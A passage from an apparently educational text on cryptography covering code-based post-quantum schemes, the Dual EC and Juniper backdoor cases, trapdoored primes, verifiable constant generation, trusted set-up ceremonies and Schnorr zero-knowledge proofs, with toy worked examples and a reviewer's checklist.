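| Scheme | Security level | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic McEliece (mceliece348864) | Lowest | 261,120 | 96 |
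| ML-KEM-512 | Lowest | 800 | 768 |
| HQC-1 | Lowest | 2,241 | 4,433 |
| Classic McEliece (mceliece8192128) | Highest | 1,357,824 | 208 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Highest | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| HQC-5 | Highest | 7,237 | 14,421 |

A large key matters little if users install it once and keep it for years, and the tiny ciphertexts then save bandwidth. Large keys work poorly for web browsing, where a browser normally sends a new public key with each connection.

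### HQC

HQC, short for Hamming Quasi-Cyclic, avoids the disguised-code assumption because it uses a public code that anyone can decode. The secret removes most of the noise from the ciphertext, and the public code corrects the rest. The structure is close to ML-KEM's. A toy version with seven bits works as follows, with all rotations to the right:

1. **Keys.** The receiver picks a random string, 1100101. The receiver rotates it by a secret 3 places, which gives 1011100, and flips a secret bit, the third, to get 1001100. Both 1100101 and 1001100 are public.
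2. **Encrypt.** The sender picks a secret rotation of 5 places. Rotating the first public string and flipping the second bit gives 0110111. Rotating the second public string and flipping the fourth bit gives 0111010. To send the bit 1, the sender adds 1111111 to this second result and gets 1000101. To send 0, the sender adds nothing. The ciphertext is 0110111 and 1000101.
3. **Decrypt.** The receiver rotates 0110111 by 3 places, which gives 1110110, and adds it to 1000101. The result is 0110011. Most of its bits are 1, so the message is 1.

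Both parts contain the original random string rotated by 3 + 5 places, so these copies cancel. This leaves 1111111 with three flipped bits, and a majority vote can correct up to three. In the real scheme, HQC, the strings have at least 17,669 bits, and each secret rotation becomes a sum of dozens of rotations. About a third of the bits are wrong after the receiver cancels the shared part, so HQC uses a much stronger public code than a majority vote.

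An attacker has to find the secret rotations and flipped bits from the public strings, which amounts to decoding a random quasi-cyclic code, in which each row of a block is a rotation of the row before. HQC has no hidden Goppa code for the August attack to detect. It does assume that the rotations, a structure much like the one ML-KEM uses to save space, make decoding no easier. Published attacks have gained little from this structure so far.

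### Where the standards stand

NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM and planned to publish a draft standard about a year later and a final one in 2027. *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, December 2026) reported that the backup was still unfinished. According to Ivezic, NIST passed over Classic McEliece because its keys are large and interest in using it was limited, not because of doubts about its security.

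The international standards body ISO (2026) added Classic McEliece to its encryption standard in June, two months before the August attack. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, had recommended the scheme since 2020. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Classic McEliece* that by October the BSI was advising against new deployments, although no practical attack exists.

The lattice results in November made alternatives more valuable, and CIRG urged standards bodies to approve more varied designs even if they are less efficient. But by then the best-studied code-based scheme had lost much of its safety margin. Codes also compete with FrodoKEM, which is in ISO's June standard too and avoids the November attack because it uses unstructured lattices. FrodoKEM's public keys take about 16 kilobytes at a middle security level, far less than Classic McEliece's. Codes are still useful as a second layer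 of protection. The VPN provider Mullvad, for example, combines Classic McEliece with ML-KEM. In August Ivezic advised organisations with such combinations to keep them, and to look for any system that relies on Classic McEliece alone.

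## Finding out whether a published constant hides a trapdoor

In the schemes described so far, users generate their own keys and keep their own trapdoors. But many standards also fix a constant that everyone uses, such as a prime or a point on a curve. Whoever writes the standard could choose a secret first, compute the constant from it, and publish only the constant. They would then hold a trapdoor to every system that follows the standard.

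The best-known case is Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST made a standard in 2006. Such a generator stretches a small amount of real randomness into a long stream of numbers. Computers use some of these numbers as secret keys and send others unencrypted over the network, for example when a browser and a server set up a secure connection. An eavesdropper who sees the public numbers must not be able to work out the secret ones.

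### How Dual EC works

Dual EC keeps a secret number called the state and uses two public constants, P and Q. At each step, it combines the state with Q to get an output, and combines the state with P to get the next state. In a toy version modulo 23, Q is 2 and P is 8. A state s gives the output 2ˢ and the next state 8ˢ:

| State | Output (2ˢ mod 23) | Next state (8ˢ mod 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
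| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 18 | 13 | 12 |

An outsider has to find a discrete logarithm to get from an output back to its state. The author has a shortcut because they picked a secret d = 3 and computed P as 2³ = 8. Since 8ˢ = (2ˢ)³, the next state is always the cube of the output. When the author sees the output 16, they compute 16³ = 4,096, which leaves remainder 2, so the next state is 2. They can then run the generator and predict 4, 13 and every later output without ever learning that the first state was 4.

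The real generator uses points on the elliptic curve P-256. Cryptographers write the operation on points as addition, so dQ means d copies of Q added together. The hidden relation is P = dQ. A state s gives the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, whose x-coordinate is the next state.

The generator outputs only 240 of the 256 bits of the x-coordinate of sQ, so someone who knows d tries all 65,536 values of the 16 missing bits. About half of these values match no point on the curve, and the generator's next output shows which of the remaining ones is correct.

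### The warning and the withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, drew public attention to the problem in August 2007 with *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had replaced Q with a point whose secret they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They pointed out that the standard did not explain where Q came from, so nobody could tell whether its designer knew d, but said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

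Some people involved in the standard had known of the problem for years. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the history through emails, drafts and patent filings. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a more standard way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In January 2005 two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a patent application.

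In 2005, Ferguson also reported the attack to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was preparing its own version of the standard. According to Kelsey, the NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for users to generate their own points, but it advised against doing so, and a product with its own points could not get federal certification.

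*The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues, September 2013) reported on leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption. The New York Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw Shumow and Ferguson found. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software.

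Nobody has published d, the trapdoor value for Dual EC, but NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the first reports appeared. In April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the draft of its revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version, which also omits it. Threatpost's *NSA Official* quotes Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, calling the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC "regrettable".

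### How hard Dual EC was to exploit

In April 2014 Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues posted results showing that the attack on Dual EC worked in practice (*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, 2014). They put their own constant Q into widely used TLS software, recorded connections, and recovered the session keys on a cluster of 16 processors. Although these results were already public, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May that he had challenged critics to make their own constants and show that the attack worked in real life, and that no one had done it.

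| Software | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, with traffic from earlier connections | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, from a single connection | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number unknown | 83 minutes |

The times vary because the programs reveal different amounts of output. A TLS server normally sends 28 random bytes, two fewer than a full block of Dual EC output, so the attacker has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. The C version of BSAFE also sent a 32-byte session number from the same stream, which gave the attacker a complete block. OpenSSL mixed the time, a counter and its process number into the state before each request, and the attacker had to guess any of these values they did not already know. A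 bug that certification had missed prevented the certified version of OpenSSL from running Dual EC, so the researchers fixed it first.

An attacker can do all this later from recorded traffic. If the server signs with DSA or its elliptic-curve version, breaking one connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server.

A revision in March 2007 had made the back door more useful. In the 2006 version, fresh input could change the state between an output and the next update. An attacker who had seen only one block knew what the next state would have been without the input, but could not correct for the input. The revision added an update before the input arrives, so the attacker can compute the updated state and then only has to guess the input. The official reason for the revision was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state.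 Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have protected them without repairing the back door.

### The Juniper case

In October 2008 Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen VPN devices. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's. It later said that a second generator processed Dual EC's output, so an attacker would never see that output directly.

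Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that the second generator never ran. It was supposed to fill a 32-byte buffer in a loop, but the loop shared its counter with the routine that called Dual EC. That routine left the counter at 32, so the loop ended immediately and the device sent out the Dual EC output still in the buffer. The same release increased the length of the random values sent during connection setup from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes an attacker needs.

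In 2012 someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q. They also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the test still passed. The output looked as random as before, and testing it could not have revealed the switch. Juniper discovered the change in a code review and disclosed it in December 2015.

To confirm what the intruder could do, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q whose secret they knew. They set up VPN connections in three configurations and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic.

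Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. The company has never explained how it generated that point, so outsiders do not know whether anyone could decrypt the traffic before 2012. After press coverage of the research, Juniper promised to remove Dual EC.

### Primes that are easy for their maker

A prime can also hide a trapdoor. Diffie–Hellman key exchange and DSA signatures rely on discrete logarithms modulo a prime, and many users share the same one. The number field sieve, a factoring method, can also compute these logarithms, using two polynomials that share a root modulo the prime. It runs much faster if one polynomial has very small coefficients and the other has degree 1. For an ordinary prime, nobody can find such a good pair. In 1992 Daniel Gordon described how a prime's maker could choose the polynomials first and compute the prime from them.

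For example, the maker picks the polynomial 2x³ + x + 1 and the fraction 10/7. Setting x = 10/7 and multiplying by 7³ to clear the fractions gives

2 × 1,000 + 490 + 343 = 2,833,

which is prime. The polynomials 2x³ + x + 1 and 7x − 10 therefore have a common root modulo 2833. The maker publishes only the prime.

An outsider who guesses the cubic can confirm the guess by finding a root modulo 2833 that equals a simple fraction. One root is 2025, which equals 10/7 modulo 2833 because 7 × 2025 leaves remainder 10. When the prime is large, a random root would rarely equal such a simple fraction. To keep the trapdoor hidden, the maker has to choose from so many polynomials that trying them all would take longer than attacking the prime directly.

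Most experts on a panel at the 1992 Eurocrypt conference thought hiding a trapdoor in a prime would be difficult. The primes they discussed had 512 bits, which left too few suitable polynomials. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (Fried, Gaudry and colleagues, 2016) showed that hiding one had become practical at 1,024 bits. Its polynomial has degree 6 and coefficients of up to 11 bits, which allows slightly more than 2⁸⁰ choices. The best attack that ignores the trapdoor takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, each requiring less computation than testing one polynomial.

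Creating the prime took 12 core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. Preparing to use the trapdoor took about 400 core-years, which the team spread over academic clusters for a little over two months. After that, a single discrete logarithm took 80 minutes on up to 500 cores. The preparation is done only once for each prime, so the maker can then attack one connection after another that uses it. As a demonstration, the team found the logarithm of a number made from the first 308 digits of π, and anyone can check the answer.

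For comparison, the record computation for an ordinary 768-bit prime took about 5,000 core-years. The same computation for an ordinary 1,024-bit prime was thought to require special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Fried and colleagues estimated that a trapdoored 2,048-bit prime would take its maker 6.4 billion core-years, which is out of reach for now but far less than a prime of that length should require.

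The team also searched about 2.1 million primes from web servers, SSH servers and PGP keys. They found only primes with an obvious special form, such as 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1093337, which 170 servers were using. Their search could detect only poorly hidden polynomials, so it provides little evidence about whether any maker followed Gordon's advice.

A cruder trapdoor is a modulus that is not prime. Someone who knows its factors can solve a smaller discrete logarithm problem for each one and combine the answers. A primality test detects this, but Dorey, Chang-Fong and Essex point out in *Indiscreet Logs* (2017) that software typically accepts the numbers it receives without checking that they are safe. If the modulus fails the test, an examiner who cannot factor it cannot tell whether it is a trapdoor or a mistake.

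### What an examiner can establish

Someone who holds one of these secrets can prove it by publishing it. Anyone can then check that dQ = P, or recompute the prime from the two polynomials. The holder can also answer challenges from an examiner, who might run a private copy of Dual EC, hand over a few dozen bytes of output, and ask for the bytes that follow. With a suspect prime, the examiner can ask for the discrete logarithm of a random number. A correct answer shows that the person can break the system, though they might be using an unpublished algorithm instead of a trapdoor.

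The absence of a secret is much harder to show. In the toy version of Dual EC, an honest author who picks 8 at random and a dishonest one who computes 2³ publish the same number. The number of points on P-256 is prime, so some d links any P and Q the author might choose. An examiner therefore needs to know whether anyone has that d, which can't be determined from the points. Finding d would mean solving a discrete logarithm on P-256, the curve that some reports in December 2026 described as broken. Even then, the examiner would not know who had d in 2006.

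Whether a prime has a trapdoor depends on the number itself, since an ordinary prime has no such convenient pair of polynomials. A complete search for the pair would settle the question, but the maker can make the search as long as they like by choosing the pair from a larger set.

An examiner can still find out several useful things:

- **What a secret would be worth.** Replace the constant with one whose secret you know, then try the attack on the real product. This shows what a holder could do, whether or not there is one.
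- **Whether the constant has changed.** Compare it with the published standard and with earlier releases. This comparison would have exposed the 2012 switch in ScreenOS, though not the reason for it.
- **Whether it fails a cheap test.** Check that a supposed prime is prime and is not close to a power of two, and search for poorly hidden polynomials.
- **How the author chose it.** Ask for a procedure that outsiders can repeat, such as hashing a published seed. If there is none, look for drafts, emails and contracts. The case against the NSA came from documents like these.

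### Warning signs

Dual EC, the Juniper devices and the unexplained primes now in use have several features in common, although not every case has all of them:

- The author does not say where the constant came from. The internet standard RFC 5114 gives no seeds for its primes, yet more than 900,000 web servers chose its groups in September 2016.
- Many users share the constant, so one secret exposes all of them. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues found that 37% of the million most popular websites supported the same 1,024-bit Diffie–Hellman group.
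- Users have a reason not to replace it. It may be the default, or they may lose their certification if they change it.
- The design has no clear advantage over alternatives that need no such constant. Dual EC was about a hundred times slower than the other generators in its standard, and its output was measurably biased.
- The system reveals more raw output than it needs to. An NSA employee co-wrote a 2008 proposal for TLS to send longer random values, which would have made Dual EC about 65,000 times cheaper to attack in some software.
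- The people in charge leave out simple repairs. Discarding about half the bits of each output would have closed the back door in Dual EC and reduced its bias.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. RSA Security's chairman said the company had made Dual EC its default to meet government certification requirements, and some programmers choose primes close to a power of two because such primes make arithmetic faster. But a user can avoid a suspect constant without settling its author's motives. Anyone can generate a new Diffie–Hellman prime, and the standard that contained Dual EC offered three other random number generators.

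## Generating constants that outsiders can check

An author cannot easily prove afterwards that a constant hides no trapdoor, but can choose the constant in a way that makes cheating difficult. A dishonest author might compute the constant from a secret, as in Dual EC, or might know of a rare weakness and search for a constant that has it.

*SoK*, a survey of cryptographic set-ups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, describes hashing a public string to get each constant. This prevents an author from choosing a secret first and deriving the constant from it. If Dual EC's designers had generated P and Q this way, they would have had to solve a discrete logarithm to find the secret linking the two points. Hashing does much less to stop an author from searching for a constant with a property they want, because they can hash as many strings as they like.

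### Familiar numbers and published seeds

A nothing-up-my-sleeve number comes from a source the designer did not invent, such as the digits of π. The hash function MD5 uses the sines of the numbers from 1 to 64, and SHA-1 uses the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Anyone who trusts such a number assumes that the designer had few equally natural alternatives.

Other authors publish a seed and hash it to get the constant. The NSA did this in the late 1990s for the elliptic curves that NIST standardised. P-256 has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, and anyone can check that b matches the SHA-1 hash of a published 160-bit seed. As long as nobody can invert SHA-1, this shows that the NSA did not choose b first and then find a seed to fit. But the standard does not explain where the seed came from.

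Several standards called such curves "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that users verify only a hash computation, which would succeed even if the seed were not random. The cryptographer Michael Scott had made a similar point in 1999. If the NSA knew of a weakness in one curve in a million, it could have tried a million seeds.

Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who supplied the curves, eventually explained the seeds in emails published by Bernstein and Lange (2024) in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*. He said they were hashes of a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter, but that nobody could remember the exact words. *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* reports that Weis asked NIST for its records in 2019 and NIST replied that it had none.

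Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 for the phrases behind five of the seeds, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. By August 2024, Bernstein and Lange had heard of several attempts to find the phrases, apparently all unsuccessful.

Finding them would solve the mystery but would not clear the NSA. Bernstein and Lange calculate that there are 1,330 ways to name two or three colleagues from an office of 20 people. Variations in wording, punctuation and counter format raise the number of plausible jokes to far more than a billion, so the NSA could have searched through jokes as easily as through random seeds.

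Valsorda does not think the NSA rigged the curves. He cites an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that the weakness would have to affect a huge number of curves, and that other researchers would have found it within 25 years. He adds that it would make a poor back door because anyone else who discovered it could exploit it too. Bernstein and Lange reply that finding a weakness depends on studying the right kind of attack, and that few experts were looking. They also describe a search that works for much rarer weaknesses. An attacker looks for a seed whose curve has the same number of points as a weak curve, then finds a map that carries discrete logarithms from one curve to the other. They estimate that the computers for this would have cost about 10% of the NSA's annual budget at the time.

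The attack on P-256 reported in December 2026 does not settle the argument. If it works on 256-bit curves in general, as Valsorda has inferred, the choice of seed made no difference to it. But the attack would show that researchers outside the NSA can miss a serious weakness in these curves for decades. NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023) had kept the curves on its recommended list.

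### How much choice the author has left

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how easily an author could search for a bad curve. They used a visible pattern to stand for a secret weakness. They chose seeds freely and looked for a curve whose coefficient b began with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, as about one in four billion does. Using the same prime as P-256, they found one in seven hours on 41 graphics cards.

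A German-led group called Brainpool had tried to prevent this in 2005 by taking its seeds from π and e. Bernstein and colleagues showed that an author can search through recipes instead of seeds. One of their recipes hashes the cosine of 1 with a counter, using SHA-3, and takes the first curve that passes the usual security tests. Each step looks reasonable, yet one of the curve's coefficients contains BADA55, which happens by chance about once in 136,000 times. They had tried about a million recipes by combining these choices:

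| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Familiar constant, such as π, e, √2 or cos 1, or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| How to extract bits from the constant | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length and byte order of the hash input | 12 |
| How to get the curve's two coefficients from the seed | 8 |

These rounded figures multiply to about 880,000.

Now suppose that one curve in a million has a secret weakness. Each recipe produces what is effectively a random curve, so the author has to try a million recipes on average to find a weak one. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the chance of finding at least one among N curves as

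1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

where ε is the fraction of curves that are weak. With ε at one in a million, a thousand recipes give the author a 0.1% chance, a million give 63%, and three million give 95%. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that also varying the prime and other details would provide more than a billion recipes.

Users see only the recipe that the author publishes. In the researchers' experience, people shown a single recipe find it very hard to believe that a million others would have looked just as natural.

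Users might not check that a published procedure generates the constants they use. Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's original procedure and found that it produced none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits. Brainpool had published a working procedure a few years after the original, but the researchers could find no public mention of the mismatch.

Authors can reduce their freedom further by skipping hashing and taking the smallest coefficient that passes a fixed set of tests. *ECC NUMS Curves and Curve Generation* (2014), a proposed internet standard, required a simple procedure with no secret or random inputs. According to Bernstein and Lange, this approach still allows hundreds of thousands of curves, because the author chooses the tests, the prime and the form of the equation. Choosing the fastest curve that meets stated security criteria allows hundreds of curves. Valsorda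 considers such rules overrated, since reasonable people disagree about which choice is best.

### Taking the choice away from the author

An author can avoid this argument by publishing the exact program for generating the constants, then running it on a random value that did not exist when the program was published. The author gets only one try, so the program can be as arbitrary as they like, and the chance of hitting a one-in-a-million weakness stays at one in a million. This assumes that the author did not announce several programs and keep the best result, and could not influence the random value.

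That value can come from a randomness beacon, a public source that publishes fresh, unpredictable numbers at set times. Some projects use the hash of a future Bitcoin or Ethereum block, but Wang and colleagues warn that whoever produces the block can manipulate the result. A Bitcoin miner who dislikes a block's hash can discard the block and give up the reward. If the hash decides a coin toss, being able to discard one block raises the miner's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4. Discarding blocks helps much less if the miner wants a curve with a rare weakness. For an even chance of getting a weakness that affects one curve in a million, the miner would need to discard about 700,000 blocks.

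Several parties can also produce a random value together by commit-and-reveal. Each picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number, and the result is the XOR of all the numbers. If even one party picks at random and keeps the number secret until the others have committed, nobody can choose the result. Without the hashes, the last party could look at the other numbers and choose their own to produce any result they want.

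The last party can still refuse to reveal its number. If the rules leave out missing numbers, 20 colluding parties who wait until the end can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) results. The organisers can penalise anyone who refuses, or add a final computation so slow that nobody knows the result before the deadline for revealing.

ML-KEM avoids the problem by not sharing its matrix between users. Each time someone generates a key, their software picks a random 32-byte seed, hashes it to produce the matrix, and includes the seed in the public key so that senders can derive the same matrix. An owner who searched for a weak matrix would only weaken their own key. An attacker who does a lot of computation to prepare for one matrix also has to start again for the next. This suits ML-KEM because its matrices are quick to generate. For elliptic curves, Bernstein and Lange argue that moving everyone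 to a larger shared curve takes less computation than giving each user their own, and makes the same attacks harder.

### When a trapdoor has to exist

Some short zero-knowledge proofs, including a widely used kind called Groth16, need constants that hashing cannot provide. The set-up must produce a list of the form

g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³), …

from a secret number τ. Anyone who learns τ can prove false claims. In the cryptocurrency Zcash, they could create counterfeit coins.

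In a trusted set-up ceremony, many people build the list together so that nobody ever knows τ. Here is a toy version with two powers, modulo 23 and with g = 2:

1. Alice secretly picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8 and 2⁹ = 6.
2. Bob secretly picks 5. He raises 8 to the power 5 and 6 to the power 5² = 25, and publishes 16 and 9.
3. Alice and Bob delete their secrets.

The final list is 2^τ and 2^(τ²) for τ = 3 × 5 = 15. Bob never saw the 3 and Alice never saw the 5. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider would have to find a discrete logarithm to recover τ.

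One honest participant is enough to keep τ secret. If 999 of 1,000 participants pool their secrets, they still can't calculate τ, because they are missing the last person's random number, which is one of its factors. Once that person has deleted the number, nobody can get it by hacking or bribing them. NCC Group, a security company that audited part of a Zcash ceremony, notes that each extra contributor makes it more likely that at least one is honest. But if everyone runs the same program and its random numbers are predictable, an attacker can work out all the secrets even if every participant is honest.

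Each participant also publishes a proof that they knew the number they used, that the list still consists of successive powers, and that their number was not zero, since a zero would have erased everyone else's contribution. Anyone can use the full transcript to check how the final list was derived from the first, and each participant can confirm that it includes their contribution. The transcript cannot show that anyone deleted their secret, or that the participants were not all working together.

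The last participant could try many secrets and keep the one whose final list they prefer. To prevent this, some ceremonies finish by multiplying τ by a number from a randomness beacon. That number is public, so if all the participants pool their secrets, they can multiply it in and recover τ. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong about secrecy when they write that a secure beacon protects the set-up even if every participant is malicious.

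### The Zcash and Ethereum ceremonies

Zcash held its first ceremony in 2016 with six participants, including Edward Snowden and Peter Todd, a sceptical Bitcoin developer who later gave a talk about it called *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*. The participants handled their secrets on computers that had never been connected to a network, and destroyed the machines afterwards. The method did not scale to more people, and anyone who dropped out could halt the ceremony.

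A later method let people join for a single turn and leave. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* (2018) reports 87 contributions to a general first stage and more than 90 to a second stage specific to Zcash. Two participants took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to generate random numbers.

In March 2018 Zcash engineers discovered a flaw in the first set-up that the participants' honesty could not have prevented. The set-up followed a research paper that specified unnecessary extra values. Anyone with those values and one valid proof could make proofs of false claims without knowing τ. The team removed the transcript from public view and disclosed the flaw in February 2019, after the network had moved to new constants. Wang and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited it.

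Ethereum's ceremony, which produced constants for handling more data on the network, ran for 208 days in 2023 and received 141,416 contributions. Ethereum Foundation (2024) says many came from linked addresses, so fewer people than that took part. Extra contributions from the same person do no harm, since the result is secure as long as one participant keeps their secret. Participants could choose from several independently written programs, and one group took its random numbers from a satellite.

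Wang and colleagues found more than 40 ceremonies of this kind. All relied on a central coordinator, who could have turned contributors away, and many transcripts are no longer available. Newer proof systems don't need a secret set-up, but their proofs are generally larger or slower to check.

### A reviewer's checklist

For any published constant:

- Run the author's procedure yourself and compare the result with the constant in the standard and in the product.
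- List every arbitrary choice in the procedure, estimate the alternatives for each, and multiply. Use the formula above to see how rare a weakness the author could have found.
- Look for dated evidence that the author published the exact program before the random value existed, and for earlier attempts that they abandoned.
- Find out who could have influenced the random value, and what the rules said about anyone who refused to reveal their number.
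- Ask whether users need to share the constant at all.

For a set-up ceremony:

- Verify the whole transcript, preferably with software that the organisers did not write.
- Confirm that the product uses the ceremony's final output.
- Find at least one participant you trust, and ask whether they checked that their contribution was included, what software they used, where their random numbers came from and how they destroyed their secret.
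- Have someone check the mathematical specification separately, including whether the ceremony publishes any values that the proofs do not need.

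## Proving that you hold a secret without revealing it

Each participant in a set-up ceremony has to prove that they know a secret number without revealing it, as does someone logging in over an insecure network. Schnorr's *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (1991) describes a short protocol for this, based on an earlier one by David Chaum, Jan-Hendrik Evertse and Jeroen van de Graaf.

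A toy version works modulo 23 with powers of 2, which repeat every 11 steps:

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1.

Exponents can therefore be reduced modulo 11. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is 2⁷ = 13.

1. The prover picks a random exponent, here 3, and sends the commitment 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, here 4.
3. The prover multiplies the secret by the challenge, adds the random exponent, and sends the response 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11.
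4. The verifier computes 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴. Both are 6 modulo 23, so the verifier accepts.

The two sides match because 13 is 2⁷, so both equal 2 to the power 3 + 4 × 7. The random exponent, 3, hides the secret, 7. Without it, the response would be 4 × 7, and the verifier could divide by 4 to get the secret.

Someone who does not know the secret can prepare for only one challenge. If they guess 5, they can pick a response, say 8, and work out which commitment would pass. Modulo 23, 2⁸ = 3 and 13⁵ = 4, so the commitment must give 3 when multiplied by 4, which makes it 18. They pass only if the challenge is 5, so their chance is 1 in 11. With a challenge of t random bits, the chance is 2⁻ᵗ. Schnorr suggested 40 bits for logging in and 72 for signatures.

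### Why the conversation reveals nothing

The same trick shows why an honest verifier learns nothing about the secret. Anyone can choose the challenge 5 and the response 8, then compute the commitment 18 that makes the conversation pass the check. There are 121 valid conversations, one for each choice of challenge and response. A real prover and verifier produce each one with probability 1/121, and so does someone who picks the challenge and response at random. The verifier could therefore have produced a record of the conversation without the prover.

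This is also why the recording would not convince anyone else. The verifier is convinced only because they saw the commitment before choosing the challenge.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the general definition of a zero-knowledge proof, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson restate in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, an efficient program called a simulator can imitate the verifier's output without interacting with the prover. The simulated output may differ from the real output, but no efficient test can tell them apart.

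"Every efficient verifier" includes dishonest ones, and Schnorr's protocol does not meet that requirement. The simulator above picks the challenge before the commitment, but a dishonest verifier could compute the challenge from the commitment, for example by hashing it. The simulator would then have to guess the challenge and start again after each wrong guess, which is practical with 11 possible challenges but not with 2⁷². Schnorr acknowledged that his protocol was not zero-knowledge in this sense, and gave only an informal argument that the responses reveal nothing useful.

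Schnorr also described how a dishonest verifier can obtain a signature if the prover uses the same key for identification and signing. A Schnorr signature is a transcript of the identification protocol in which the challenge is a hash of the commitment and the message. The verifier can therefore send that hash as the challenge, and the prover's response completes a signature on a message the prover has never seen. To prevent this, Schnorr had the prover send only a hash of the commitment, so that the verifier cannot compute the challenge.

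### What it means to know the secret

Ordinary soundness makes it unlikely that a prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, but the verifier here wants to know whether the prover knows the secret. In the modular arithmetic used here, 13 is a power of 2 whether or not the prover knows the exponent. Cryptographers therefore say that a prover knows a secret if an efficient program, called the extractor, can compute the secret by running the prover.

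For Schnorr's protocol, the extractor runs the prover until it sends 8, and saves a copy of its state. It sends the challenge 4 and gets the response 9. Then it restores the saved state, sends the challenge 1 instead, and gets 10. If s is the secret and r the random exponent, then modulo 11

r + 4s = 9 and r + s = 10.

Subtracting gives 3s = −1, so s = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 is one less than 22.

The secret can be extracted even from a prover who usually fails. Schnorr imagined a table with a row for each outcome of the prover's random choices and a column for each challenge, with a mark wherever the prover would succeed. If the prover succeeds more than twice as often as guessing would, at least half of the marks are in rows that contain two or more. The extractor finds one mark, then tries other challenges in the same row. The expected number of runs is inversely proportional to the prover's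 success rate. So anyone who can pass noticeably more often than by guessing could use their own method to compute the secret.

A real verifier cannot do this, because they cannot return the prover's memory to an earlier state. If they ask for a second proof, the prover picks a new random exponent, which adds a new unknown to the second equation. The protocol can therefore allow extraction and still reveal nothing about the secret in normal use.

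But a prover who repeats an exponent gives the verifier the same two equations that the extractor gets. This can happen if a random number generator fails, or if someone restores a virtual machine from a snapshot taken just after it chose the exponent. In 2010 hackers recovered a PlayStation 3 signing key because Sony had used the same random number for every signature in a related scheme.

The secret is also safe only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Someone who can compute the secret 7 from the public value 13 can learn it without seeing any proofs. If the attack on 256-bit elliptic curves reported in December 2026 is real, it therefore also affects Schnorr proofs that use those curves.

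### A proof for every claim with a short witness

Schnorr's protocol proves one kind of claim, but Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a zero-knowledge protocol for every problem in NP, the class of claims that have a short, quickly checkable witness. Before that, zero-knowledge proofs had covered only some claims in number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson assumed only that secure encryption exists. In *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation*, Goldreich summarises the result as needing only one-way functions.

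Their protocol is about colouring a graph. The prover claims that three colours are enough to colour every point so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The witness is such a colouring. Tselekounis (2012), in *Zero-knowledge Proofs*, sets out one round message by message:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue throughout. The prover then encrypts each point's colour separately, with fresh random choices, and sends all the ciphertexts.
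2. The verifier picks one line.
3. The prover reveals the colours of the two points it joins, along with the random choices used to encrypt them.
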